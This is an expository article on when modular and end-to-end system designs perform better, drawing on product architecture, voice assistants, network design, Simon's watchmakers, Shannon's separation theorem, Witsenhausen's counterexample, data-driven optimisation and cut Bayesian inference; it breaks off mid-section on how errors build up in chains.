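# End-to-end and modular design: when each performs better, and what modularity is worth

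## What modular and end-to-end designs are

Modular design and end-to-end design are two ways to build a system with several jobs. In a modular design, people divide the system into parts, settle what passes between them, and then work on each part separately. In an end-to-end design, they treat the system as a whole, and a choice in one place can depend on a choice anywhere else. Engineers have long debated which approach to use in vehicles, processors and computer networks. A newer form of the debate, in artificial intelligence, is whether to train several models and connect them or train one model for the whole job.

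A *module* is a part that someone can design, test or replace while knowing the rest of the system only through its interface. An *interface* is the fixed description of what passes between two parts and what each may assume about the other. A *layer* is a module that uses only the one below it and serves only the one above it. For example, an email program passes its data to the network software, which passes packets to the network card, so the email program never deals with the card. In a *modular design*, the parts interact only through their interfaces. In an *integrated design*, the makers tailor the system as a whole, making choices that cut across the boundaries between parts. These definitions leave open where the boundaries should go, a question David Parnas answered for software with his rule of "information hiding".

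### Functions and components

Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, describes a product by its functions, the components that carry them out, and the interfaces where components meet. He illustrates the difference between designs with two trailers. In the modular trailer, each function has its own component. A hitch connects the trailer to the vehicle, a box protects the cargo from the weather, a fairing reduces drag, a bed carries the load, springs cushion it, and wheels transfer its weight to the road. The other trailer is a shell in two halves. Slots in the shell leave strips of material that act as springs, and the cargo hangs on straps from the upper strips. Because the shell is both the weather protection and the suspension, a designer can't change one without affecting the other.

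Ulrich's definition requires both a one-to-one match between functions and components and interfaces free of coupling. Two components are coupled if a change to one forces a change to the other before the product will work. For example, a heavier load needs a thicker bed. If the box grips the edge of the bed in a slot, a thicker bed needs a wider slot, and therefore a new box. If the box is bolted on top instead, the bed can be made thicker without changing the box. The interface then consists of the dimensions of the contact surfaces, the positions and sizes of the bolt holes, and the largest force the joint must bear.

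Modularity is a matter of degree. Ulrich writes that physically adjacent components are "almost always coupled to some extent", since running one 1,000°C hotter would force a redesign of nearly anything next to it. He therefore judges coupling only by changes that somebody might usefully want to make. Most products combine modular and integrated parts. Some fast motorcycles have no separate frame, because the engine and transmission casing is strong enough to serve as one, but their ignition is an ordinary set of replaceable parts. A tyre works as a module in a larger product even though its inside is thoroughly integrated.

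A system can also be modular in one respect and integrated in another. The Open Group's *Product Architecture*, part of an industry standard, adopts Stefano Miraglia's definitions, in which both properties are relative "in dimension and degree", so a system can have more of one without having less of the other. Asking how far a change can spread through a design is more useful than asking whether the design is "modular", and *Product Architecture* recommends a measure of this called propagation cost. It is roughly how much of the system a change to one part can affect, directly or through other parts.

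### A voice assistant, built two ways

Companies have built voice assistants with both modular and end-to-end designs. The modular version has three models. A speech recogniser turns the user's speech into text, a language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text) writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. This is a *cascade*, a chain of separately built models in which each takes the previous one's output as input. Both interfaces between the models are plain text. In the end-to-end version, a single model takes in sound and produces sound.

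An end-to-end design can keep tone of voice and pacing, which a cascade loses when the recogniser turns speech into text. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* criticises cascades for this loss. But a person can read the text a cascade produces. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends a cascade to anyone who wants to store the transcript, run a policy check before the reply goes out, or replace one stage and keep the others.

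OpenAI's voice products show how unsettled the choice between modular and end-to-end design is. According to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice chained three models, lost information between them and answered slowly. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model to listen and speak, but still had to wait for the user to finish. GPT‑Live, released in July 2026, can listen and speak at once (full duplex), but it passes web searches and hard questions to a separate language model, GPT‑5.5 at launch. OpenAI removed the boundary between hearing and answering, and later added one between conversation and reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, people strongly preferred GPT‑Live to Advanced Voice Mode, but the two products differ in so many other ways that the result is weak evidence about the effect of the boundaries.

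Cascades also remain in use. *DuplexCascade* (2026) describes them as the design of most deployed systems and presents one that can listen and speak at once. *X-Talk* (2025) reports a carefully optimised cascade that responds in under a second. Both papers promote their own systems, but they show that a cascade need not be slow or require strict turn-taking.

### What "end-to-end" means

The phrase has at least four meanings, and people who use it in one sense often cite evidence that belongs to another.

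*End-to-end training* means fitting all the parts of a learned system together, using only the error of the final output. In the voice assistant, it would adjust the recogniser according to the error in the spoken reply, without anyone marking the transcript right or wrong. Even this sense of the term varies in use. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023), a survey, finds several readings in speech recognition: one computation that joins all the components, a search that consults every source of knowledge before making any decision, a single kind of training data, or training from scratch without help from earlier models. A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. In speech translation, *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) concludes that many models described as end-to-end don't fully meet the description, because their builders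 made compromises to get around a shortage of data.

*Design across layers* is another name for integrated design, and it needs no learning. An engineer lets one layer use information that strict layering would hide from it, or redesigns several layers at once. A small example is a video application that changes its compression when the radio signal weakens.

The *end-to-end argument* in networking is a separate idea, about which part of a system should perform a given function. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) use the example of copying a file from one computer to another. The disk may return bad data, the software may make a copying mistake, the memory may introduce an error, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either machine may crash. A network that guarantees perfect delivery prevents only the network errors. The file-transfer program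 must still read the finished copy back from the disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents), compare it with the original's, and start again if they differ. This check makes sure the copy is right whether or not the network is especially reliable.

Programmers at MIT assumed their data was safe because a network there checked each packet on every hop between gateways. But the data had no protection while it was in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The files' owners had to repair them by hand from old printed listings.

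The argument has limits, and Saltzer and his co-authors give them. If a network loses one message in a hundred, the chance that a long file arrives whole shrinks exponentially with its length, so some checking lower down is well worth having. They justify it as an aid to speed, never as a substitute for the final check. The answer also depends on what the ends are. In a live phone call, a network that holds up the sound to resend a damaged packet does more harm than the damage, since the listener can just ask the speaker to repeat. For a recorded message the delay is harmless and accuracy matters more. Saltzer and colleagues call their principle a guideline and offer it as a way to organise layered systems, which makes it advice for modular designers. (A later memo from the Internet's Network Working Group notes that the principle began as a question of where not to put functions and has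 since taken on wider concerns, such as keeping the network open.)

An *end-to-end proof* is a mathematical proof that covers every layer of a system. One way to build one is to prove each module separately and combine the results.

Only end-to-end training and design across layers are alternatives to modular design. The network argument and the spanning proof are both compatible with it.

### Three times at which a boundary can exist

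A boundary can exist at design time, when people divide up the work, at training time, when they fit each part separately to its own data, and at run time, when the working system passes a limited message from one part to another. Systems have a boundary at one of these stages but not another more often than one might expect.

The simplest case occurs in ordinary software. A programmer writes two separate functions, and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, copies one into the other so the program runs faster. The boundary between the functions then exists only in the source code.

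In learned systems, the training method often doesn't follow from how the system is built or run. *End-to-End Neural Segmental Models for Speech Recognition* (2017) deals with recognisers that have a distinct encoder and decoder, which builders can train jointly or in stages without changing the system's structure. *Consistent Transcription and Translation of Speech* (2020), on systems that both transcribe and translate speech, likewise treats joint training and joint inference as separate properties. Joint inference means that the system doesn't produce the transcript and the translation independently at run time. A plain cascade meets this definition without joint training, because its translator reads the transcript.

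Even a system designed without a boundary can behave as if it has one. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares models that accept speech directly with cascades built on the same underlying language model, so differences in the language model can't explain the results. One of the speech models, Ultravox, behaved almost identically to its matching cascade, as if it first transcribed the speech and then reasoned about the transcript. Another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently from its cascade. The paper examines the internals of only these two architectures, so it is unclear how common hidden cascades are. A claim that end-to-end beats modular, or the reverse, means little unless we know which boundary one system had and the other lacked.

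### Nearly decomposable systems

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the standard explanation of why a complicated system can be divided into parts and studied one part at a time. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he observes that in many systems the parts interact with each other, but much more weakly than the elements inside each part do. He calls such a system *nearly decomposable*.

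His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperatures within each room even out after a few hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. In a table of the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, with each room's cubicles listed together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal and the numbers outside the blocks are zero or small.

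In any system with such a table, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in aggregate. For example, once the temperature within each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest, and readings from single cubicles add nothing.

That thermometer is a good example of an interface because it reports only the room's temperature, which is all that the other rooms respond to. The transcript in a voice assistant is the same sort of summary. It works only when the right reply depends on the user's words and not on how the user said them.

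### The two watchmakers

Simon also had an argument for why complicated systems tend to have parts within parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each build watches of 1,000 pieces, and customers often interrupt them by phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start over. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only the unit he is working on. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies: 100 subassemblies, 10 larger units, and the watch itself.

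Suppose each man has a 1% chance of getting a call each time he adds a piece. Tempus adds 1,000 pieces without a call about 44 times in a million attempts. (A file of 1,000 packets has the same chance of arriving without a loss on the network that loses one message in a hundred.) Hora completes a unit of ten pieces without a call about nine times in ten. Simon calculated from these odds that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

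The true figure is about half that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out the mistake and gives a correct derivation. Let p be the chance of interruption at each piece. Adding one more piece takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before every try the watchmaker must have rebuilt everything that comes before it. If S(k) is the expected number of steps to assemble k pieces, then

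S(k) = (1 + S(k − 1)) / (1 − p), with S(0) = 0,

which works out to

S(k) = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p.

At p = 0.01, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps to finish a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each of his 111 units, or roughly 1,174 in all, so Tempus needs about 1,973 times as many. Simon mistakenly counted the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per completed assembly.

The size of Hora's advantage depends heavily on p. With a call at one piece in 1,000, the same formula gives Tempus about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116, so Hora's lead is much smaller but still useful. With a call at one in 10,000, Tempus needs about 1,052 steps and Hora about 1,111, so Tempus is ahead. Hora always has 110 extra joining steps, and below roughly one call in 5,000 pieces, they outnumber the steps he saves by losing less work to each call.

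The parable also doesn't compare how well the watches run, since Simon stipulates that both are very fine. Saltzer tells his students that the paper contains no arguments against hierarchy, and he offers three: a hierarchical design may need more components, it may rule out a function that somebody needs, and the right division can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

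## When designing the parts separately loses nothing

Outside Simon's parable, designers usually don't know in advance whether a modular design will perform as well as an integrated one. For a few well-defined problems, though, mathematicians have proved that it will under specific conditions. The best-known example is sending data over a noisy channel.

### Shannon's separation theorem

Sending a picture over a noisy link involves two jobs. *Source coding*, or compression, describes the picture in as few bits as possible. *Channel coding* adds redundancy so that the receiver can correct the errors that noise causes. An engineer could design both together, tailoring the signal to the kind of picture and noise involved. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that under certain conditions this performs no better than designing them separately.

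His theorem uses two quantities. The *rate–distortion function* R(D) is the smallest number of bits per source symbol that lets the receiver rebuild the message with an average error of D. The *capacity* C is the largest number of bits per use of the channel that a code can deliver reliably. Suppose the sender has to convey r source symbols for each use of the channel. As Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Source-Channel Coding*, set out the theorem, separately designed codes can reach an error of D if

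r · R(D) < C,

and no design of any kind can reach it if r · R(D) is greater than C.

Separate design works here because bits are a good interface. An ideal compressor removes every regularity from the message, so its output looks like coin flips whether it came from a photograph or a song. The channel code can therefore be designed without knowing anything about the source. An ideal channel code delivers nearly every bit correctly, so the designer of the compressor doesn't need to know about the noise. The two designers only have to agree on how many bits the compressor will pass to the channel code.

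The proof assumes one sender and one receiver. It also assumes that the source and the channel are stationary and memoryless, meaning that each symbol and each disturbance is independent of earlier ones and follows the same statistics. It further assumes that the codes can work on blocks of unlimited length, so the receiver may have to wait a very long time for the first symbol.

### The Gaussian case

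Suppose the source is a stream of independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². The channel adds Gaussian noise, and the sender can use it once per number. If SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise, then

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) and C = ½ log₂(1 + SNR).

At an SNR of 3, the capacity is ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit. Setting R(D) equal to 1 gives D = σ²/4, so the best possible mean squared error is a quarter of the source variance.

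Separate codes approach this limit only with long blocks. The simplest separate design for a single number keeps only its sign, sends a positive or negative pulse, and has the receiver guess a typical value with that sign. At an SNR of 3, the receiver gets the sign wrong about 4% of the time, and the mean squared error is about 0.47σ², nearly twice the minimum of 0.25σ². Coding many numbers together reduces the error towards that minimum but adds delay.

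A much simpler integrated design reaches the limit with no delay. The sender multiplies each number by a constant to use the available power and transmits the result, with no compression or error correction. The receiver scales down the received signal, and the remaining error is σ²/(1 + SNR), which is σ²/4 at an SNR of 3.

This scheme also works better when the channel changes. If the SNR rises to 15, the error falls to σ²/16, and if the SNR drops to 1, the error rises to σ²/2, without any change at the transmitter. A pair of separate codes designed for an SNR of 3 still has an error of about σ²/4 however much the channel improves. If the channel gets worse than the codes allow for, the decoder fails and the quality collapses, which engineers call the *cliff effect*.

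But sending the raw signal is optimal only because this source and channel happen to match. If the sender can use the channel twice per number, the lowest possible error at an SNR of 3 is σ²/16. Sending each number twice and averaging reduces the error only to σ²/7. Long, separately designed source and channel codes approach σ²/16 without requiring a new scheme for this case.

### Short blocks and several users

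With short blocks, separate design performs worse than joint design. Some blocks are unusually hard to compress, and the noise is unusually bad during others. Separate designers must each leave a safety margin for one of these problems, while a joint designer can leave a single margin for both combined. Roughly, independent fluctuations of size 3 and 4 combine to a fluctuation of size 5, but separate margins of 3 and 4 add up to 7. In long blocks, both kinds of fluctuation average out and the difference disappears.

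Several results confirm this disadvantage. According to *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023), Imre Csiszár showed that joint coding makes the probability of failure shrink faster as blocks get longer, and Wang, Ingber and Kochman found further evidence in a finer approximation for finite blocks. *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime* (2012) considers random bits sent over a channel that flips 11% of them. For blocks of up to about 100 bits, it finds separate coding "vastly suboptimal". Sending these bits uncoded gives the lowest possible average error rate at any block length. Even when the source doesn't match the channel, and uncoded transmission would do worse than coding on long blocks, it can still do better on short ones.

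With several users, separate design can fail even when blocks can be arbitrarily long. Suppose two sensors each record one bit, and the pair is equally likely to be 00, 01 or 11 but is never 10. They transmit at the same time, and the receiver gets the sum of their signals, which is 0, 1 or 2. If both sensors send their bits uncoded, the sum identifies the pair every time. Separate design fails because the compressed data takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per pair, while channel codes that ignore the correlation between the sensors can deliver at most 1.5 bits per use. At that limit, the independent signals produce a sum of 1 half the time. The uncoded bits do better because their correlation makes all three sums equally likely, and compression removes that correlation.

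Despite these failures, almost every modern communication system keeps the two jobs separate. Early radio, analogue television and the first mobile networks didn't. Gündüz and colleagues explain that separation lets a single network carry voice, data and video, and lets one group of researchers improve compression while another improves transmission. For decades, researchers couldn't find joint codes that worked as well as separate ones across many kinds of source and channel. Gündüz and colleagues think neural networks trained as joint codes have changed this. They recommend these neural codes for single links where delay matters, such as video from a drone, and the modular design for larger networks. Gündüz helped develop the neural codes, so he isn't a neutral judge of them, but the advantage of joint coding on short blocks is a mathematical result that doesn't depend on how well they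 perform.

### Estimators and controllers

Control engineering has its own separation theorem. In the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* problem, a system responds linearly to its controls, Gaussian noise disturbs the system and its sensors, and the goal is to minimize a sum of squares. An example is a ship's autopilot that should keep the ship close to a given heading without turning the rudder too much. One engineer can design an estimator, which combines noisy compass readings into a best estimate of the heading. Another can decide how far to turn the rudder at each heading, as if the compass were perfect. Feeding the estimate into the second engineer's rule gives the best possible autopilot.

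The autopilot records all its rudder commands, so the estimator can allow for their effect. No rudder angle makes the heading easier or harder to estimate. Turning the rudder just to get better information would therefore be pointless, so the controller's designer can ignore the estimator.

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed what happens when two controllers don't share what they know. His problem keeps the linear system, the squared costs and the Gaussian noise. An early controller sees the starting state X₀ exactly, where X₀ has a standard deviation of σ, and moves it to X₁ = X₀ + U₁. A late controller sees X₁ only through noise with a variance of 1, and subtracts its best guess, U₂, to bring the state as near to zero as it can. The aim is to minimise

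k² · E[U₁²] + E[(X₁ − U₂)²],

where E means the average and k sets the price of the early controller's moves. The early controller sees perfectly but has to pay to act, while the late controller acts for free but sees poorly.

When a single controller sees the complete state, the best rule is linear, meaning that the action is a multiple of the state (*Joint Communication and Control*, 2024). The problem here has two controllers, one acting early and one late. In its standard version, with σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the best linear rules have the early controller do almost nothing and leave the late controller to handle the noise. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) gives the cost of these rules as about 0.96.

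Witsenhausen's alternative moves every positive state to +5 and every negative state to −5. The late controller then only needs to tell +5 from −5, which it can almost always do, and the total cost falls to about 0.40. The best rule in the paper's comparison has a cost of about 0.167. The early controller's action both changes the state and sends the late controller information about it. Designing the early controller without considering what the late controller will see ignores this second effect.

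How much this can matter depends on σ and k. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, report that linear rules are optimal for every k if σ is at most ½, and that for larger σ they are optimal only when k is above a threshold that rises towards 2. At σ = 5, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98, far above Witsenhausen's k of 0.2. This contradicts *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, which treats k = 1 with σ = 5 as a linear case and found linear rules there numerically. The disagreement may have little practical importance, since a numerical search could easily miss a small gain that comes from rare, extreme starting states. Lu and Li's proof is also very new.

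Lu and Li also found that, below the threshold, no exactly optimal rule for the early controller has a simple description, such as a finite number of polynomial pieces. An integrated design can be better than a modular one and still be very hard to find, although simple rules may come very close to the optimum.

Witsenhausen's problem is so small that the control theorist John Doyle questioned whether it was relevant to real systems. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, replied by studying two variants, one where the noise has a fixed maximum size and one where an adversary chooses the disturbance. In both, rules that round the state to a set of fixed levels could beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. They also argued that letting the controllers communicate over a separate channel doesn't remove the basic difficulty.

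### Fitting a model or fitting a decision

Many decisions rely on a statistical model, and people can also fit the model and make the decision either separately or together. Suppose a shop must decide how many units of a product to stock before it knows the demand. Each lost sale costs 99 and each unsold unit costs 1. The best stock is the level that demand exceeds only 1% of the time. At that level, one more unit has a 1% chance of saving 99 and a 99% chance of wasting 1, so adding it doesn't change the average cost.

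The shop doesn't know the distribution of demand, but it has records of past demand. There are three common ways to use them:

- *Estimate-then-optimise* is the modular method. The shop picks a family of distributions, such as the normal distributions, and finds the member under which the records are most probable (the *maximum likelihood* fit). It then works out the best stock for that distribution.
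- *Integrated estimation-optimisation* uses the same family, but picks the member whose recommended stock would have cost the least on past records.
- *Sample average approximation* uses no family of distributions. The shop just picks the stock that would have cost the least on past records.

In this example, the integrated method and sample average approximation give the same answer because every stock level is optimal for some normal distribution. The answers can differ when a few parameters determine many decisions, such as when a shop uses one estimate to set the stock of ten products.

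Suppose first that demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, in which small values are common and very large ones occur now and then. The right stock is about 461. The average cost of stocking w units is

w − 100 + 10,000 · e^(−w/100),

which is about 461 at the best stock. (The stock and the cost happen to be equal here.) An exponential distribution with a mean of 100 also has a standard deviation of 100, so a normal model fitted by maximum likelihood to plenty of data will have the same mean and standard deviation. Its top 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the shop stocks about 333. The average cost is then about 592, or 29% too much, and the shop runs out 3.6% of the time instead of 1%.

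This normal model is *misspecified*, meaning that no normal distribution describes the process that produced the data. More data doesn't help, because the shop is already using the most likely normal distribution. Choosing the stock by cost does much better. With fewer than 100 records, this means stocking the largest demand on record. With as few as 36 records, that rule beats, on average, a normal model fitted to unlimited data.

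Now suppose that demand really is normal, with an unknown mean and standard deviation. Both approaches find the right stock eventually, but the modular one needs fewer records. The variance formulas in Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, make it possible to work out how many fewer. With n records and a true standard deviation of s, the variance of the recommended stock is approximately

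(1 + 2.326²/2) · s²/n = 3.7 s²/n

for maximum likelihood, and

(0.99 × 0.01 / 0.02665²) · s²/n = 13.9 s²/n

for fitting by cost, where 0.02665 is the height of the standard bell curve at 2.326. The extra cost from a slightly wrong stock is proportional to this variance, so fitting by cost needs about 3.8 times as many records to do equally well. Maximum likelihood learns something about the top of the curve from every record, while fitting by cost relies mostly on the few records near the top. If the shop already knew the standard deviation, the modular method would need only the mean, and the ratio would be about 14.

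### How wrong the model has to be

Elmachtoub and colleagues proved in 2023 that this pattern holds for a wide class of problems with nonlinear costs. They compare methods by *regret*, the average cost of the chosen decision minus the average cost of the best one. If the model family contains the truth and there is enough data, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest regret, the integrated method comes next, and sample average approximation has the highest. The result covers the whole distribution of regret, so estimate-then-optimise is no more likely than the other methods to exceed any given level. This is because regret depends on the squares of the estimation errors, and with plenty of data no standard estimator has smaller errors than maximum likelihood. If the family doesn't contain the truth, the order reverses.

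This result is hard to use because practically every model is at least a little wrong. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) point out that their earlier ranking flips as soon as the model has any error. Their newer analysis covers limited data and measures the amount of error. They find that the integrated method produces large regrets less often than estimate-then-optimise when the model is wrong enough, but more often when the model is nearly right.

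Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, identify when the better method changes by comparing two errors. One is the random error in an estimate, which is of order 1/√n with n records. The other is the model's error, the distance between the truth and the nearest distribution in the family.

- If the model error is much smaller than 1/√n, which they call mild misspecification, random error dominates. Estimate-then-optimise has the lowest regret and sample average approximation the highest, as if the model were exactly right.
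- If the model error is much larger than 1/√n, which they call severe, the systematic error (bias) dominates. Sample average approximation is now the best and estimate-then-optimise the worst.
- If the two are of the same order, which they call balanced, estimate-then-optimise has the smallest variance and the largest bias, sample average approximation has the opposite, and the integrated method is in between on both. Any of the three can then have the lowest regret.

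The same model can therefore be good enough for a small data set and too crude for a large one. Ignoring constants, a model becomes too crude when its error exceeds about a tenth with 100 records, or about a hundredth with 10,000. If the data keeps growing, any fixed error in the model eventually becomes severe.

The kind of error also matters, and Lan and colleagues show that some kinds do almost no harm. For example, suppose the family consists of bell curves with a variance of 1 and any centre, and the true distribution is a bell curve that leans slightly to one side. No member of the family has that shape, but a slight lean is nearly the same as a slight shift of the centre, which the family can represent, so estimate-then-optimise loses almost nothing.

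In simulated stocking problems with several products, where the model had a single unknown parameter shared by all the products, the methods ranked as the theory predicted for mild and severe errors, and the integrated method did best in the balanced case. These results confirm that the theory works with realistic amounts of data, but the simulations were built to fit its assumptions, which real demand may not satisfy.

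For costs that are linear in the decision, the evidence is similar but less clear. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (Tan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Hu and colleagues that separate fitting can learn faster when the model family is right. The paper's own integrated method often made better transport and investment decisions than its rivals while making worse predictions. Its advantage was clearest when the model was more seriously wrong, which fits the theory, and when data was scarce. The scarce-data result doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because the method also includes a penalty that stops the decision from jumping when the prediction changes slightly. That penalty steadies the method when there is little data, so the result doesn't show that integration alone would help there.

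### When joint fitting spoils a sound module

In the stocking problem, joint fitting can at worst waste data, but in other problems it can give a wrong answer where separate fitting would give a right one. This happens in Bayesian statistics, where people start with a *prior*, a distribution expressing what they believe before seeing the data, and update it to a *posterior*, what they should believe afterwards.

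Large Bayesian models often consist of modules from different fields. In drug research, one module may describe how the body processes a drug and another what the drug does to the body. Researchers usually trust the first of these more, because they understand the process better. Let θ₁ be the unknown quantity in the trusted module, with its own data Y₁. The suspect module has data Y₂ and another unknown, θ₂, but it also depends on θ₁. Standard Bayesian updating uses all the data to estimate everything, so that

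p(θ₁ | Y₁, Y₂) ∝ p(θ₁ | Y₁) · p(Y₂ | θ₁).

The last factor is feedback from the suspect module. This feedback adds useful evidence about θ₁ if the module is right, but pulls the estimate of θ₁ away from its true value if the module is wrong.

*Cut inference* removes the feedback. It estimates θ₁ from Y₁ alone, and then estimates θ₂ from Y₂ for each plausible value of θ₁:

p_cut(θ₁, θ₂) = p(θ₁ | Y₁) · p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂).

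Uncertainty about θ₁ still carries over to θ₂, but Y₂ can no longer change θ₁. Information crosses the boundary in one direction only.

Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) demonstrate the problem in *Better together?* with an example from earlier work. The data are 100 clean measurements of a quantity θ₁, whose true value is 0, and 1,000 further measurements with a bias θ₂, whose true value is 1. Under the suspect module's prior, the bias is probably no more than about 0.1 or 0.2. In their simulated data, the clean measurements average 0.06 and the biased ones 1.04. Applying the standard update to these averages puts θ₁ at about 0.52, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. This estimate is badly wrong because the prior makes such a large bias so improbable that the update raises θ₁ to account for part of it. Cut inference puts θ₁ at about 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

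They also score each approach by how well it predicts the data, with higher scores being better. On the clean measurements, the trusted module alone scores −144.5. The full model scores −165, which is worse than the prior, which uses none of the data and scores −151.4. On the biased measurements, the full model does better than cut inference, scoring −1,423 against −1,443.

The harm from joint fitting therefore doesn't conflict with its success in the stocking problem. When a model is wrong, joint fitting distorts the inner quantities to improve whatever is being optimized. The shop with exponential demand would get the right stock from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 155, although the true standard deviation is 100. This error is harmless if the shop uses the distribution only to decide how much to stock, but it would cause problems if the shop also used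 that standard deviation to plan its deliveries. In the Bayesian example, people want to know the inner quantity θ₁ itself, so a better fit to Y₂ doesn't make up for a wrong estimate of θ₁.

Jacob and colleagues also examine a medical example with the same trade-off. One module uses surveys to estimate how common HPV, a cancer-causing virus, is in each of 13 countries, and another relates those rates to the number of cervical cancer cases. The full model predicts the cancer data better than cut inference does, but it does so by distorting the infection rates, and it predicts the survey data worse than the surveys' own module. The estimated link between infection and cancer is then hard to interpret, because the infection rates it relies on are no longer the ones the surveys measured.

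When the suspect module is only slightly wrong, cutting throws away useful evidence about θ₁. Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, analyse the case where the module's error is of order 1/√n, the same scale as in the stocking problem. Cut inference then has less bias but more variance than the full model, and standard statistical tests can't reliably identify which is more accurate. They propose a *semi-modular* posterior, a weighted mixture of the two, and prove that with enough data it gives more accurate estimates than cut inference under their measure of risk. The proof assumes that the trusted module is correct.

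## What is lost when one part hands its result to the next

Most modular systems lose information as a side effect, unlike cut inference, which blocks it on purpose because the researchers don't trust the module it comes from. One part summarises its findings in whatever form the interface allows, and the next part has to work from that summary. Information theory sets a limit on what such a summary can carry. How much the loss matters in practice has to be measured, and researchers have studied it most closely in speech systems and in teams of AI agents.

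### The data processing inequality

Let Y be the right answer to some question, C everything the first part has to go on, and M the message it passes to the next part. The *mutual information* I(Y; C) is the average number of bits of uncertainty about Y that someone removes by learning C. If the first part works out M from C alone, perhaps with some randomness, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

By the *data processing inequality*, M can't contain more information about Y than C does, because anyone who has C could produce M and then do whatever the receiver of M does. M and C contain equal information about Y only if M keeps everything in C that bears on Y.

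Suppose a user who says "fine" means it half the time and is annoyed the other half. If their tone always shows which, the recording contains one bit of information about their mood. The transcript is the same in both cases, so it contains no information about mood, and no language model can recover the mood from that word alone. But the transcript loses nothing if the task is to identify the word. Similarly, a self-driving car's vision module might report a pedestrian as a box, which is enough for steering around the pedestrian but not for telling whether they have seen the car.

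The loss at an interface therefore depends on what the later parts need. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* turns this into a measure for speech. If A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer, the *acoustic surplus* of a task is

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y).

The surplus should be close to zero for questions about facts or topics, and larger for emotion and sarcasm. Where it is zero, the paper predicts that a cascade and a direct speech model containing the same language model will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

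The inequality limits the best possible receiver, and real receivers perform well below that limit. A language model that has learned mostly from text may answer better from a transcript than from a recording, even though the recording contains more information. The inequality also allows the receiver to have its own evidence, which can make a small omission from the message cause a large loss in performance.

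### Sending probabilities instead of a word

Suppose a recogniser receives a word that could be "sheep" or "ship". From the sound alone, it gives "sheep" a probability of 0.55 and "ship" 0.45. The conversation has been about a harbour, and from that context the next model rates "ship" four times as likely as "sheep".

If the recogniser passes on only its top word, the next model receives "sheep". It could override that choice, but it usually shouldn't. If the recogniser is right 95% of the time on pairs like this, "sheep" counts as evidence of 19 to 1, which outweighs the context. The recogniser gave the two words nearly equal probabilities this time, but the next model doesn't receive that information.

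If the recogniser passes on both probabilities, the next model can multiply each by the weight of the context:

- "ship": 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36
- "sheep": 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11

The probability of "ship" is then 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.11), or about 0.77. (This assumes that the recogniser started with no preference between the two words, and that the sound and the context are independent evidence.)

Passing one extra number corrects the mistake while keeping the two models separate. So when an interface loses something important, designers can widen it instead of removing it. A speech recogniser can pass on its ten best transcripts instead of only one, or a graph of alternatives for each stretch of sound. A voice assistant's interface could include a field for the user's tone. Joint training is another remedy, but widening the interface doesn't require it.

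With a wider interface, the next model must be able to use the probabilities, and the recogniser must report accurate ones. If an overconfident recogniser reports 0.95 for "sheep" when the sound justifies only 0.55, the next model scores "sheep" at 0.19 and the alternative at 0.04, and the answer is "sheep" again. Anyone who replaces the recogniser must check the new one's probabilities as well as its words.

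### How errors build up, and when later parts repair them

In the simplest model of a chain, each of n parts is right with probability p, the errors are independent, and any error makes the final result wrong. The whole chain is then right with probability pⁿ. If each part is right 95% of the time, a chain of three parts is right about 86% of the time, and a chain of twenty about 36%.

Real chains often do better than this because a later part can still get the right answer from a wrong input. Suppose the first part is right with probability p, and the second part succeeds with probability a when its input is right and b when its input is wrong. The chain succeeds with probability

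p·a + (1 − p)·b.

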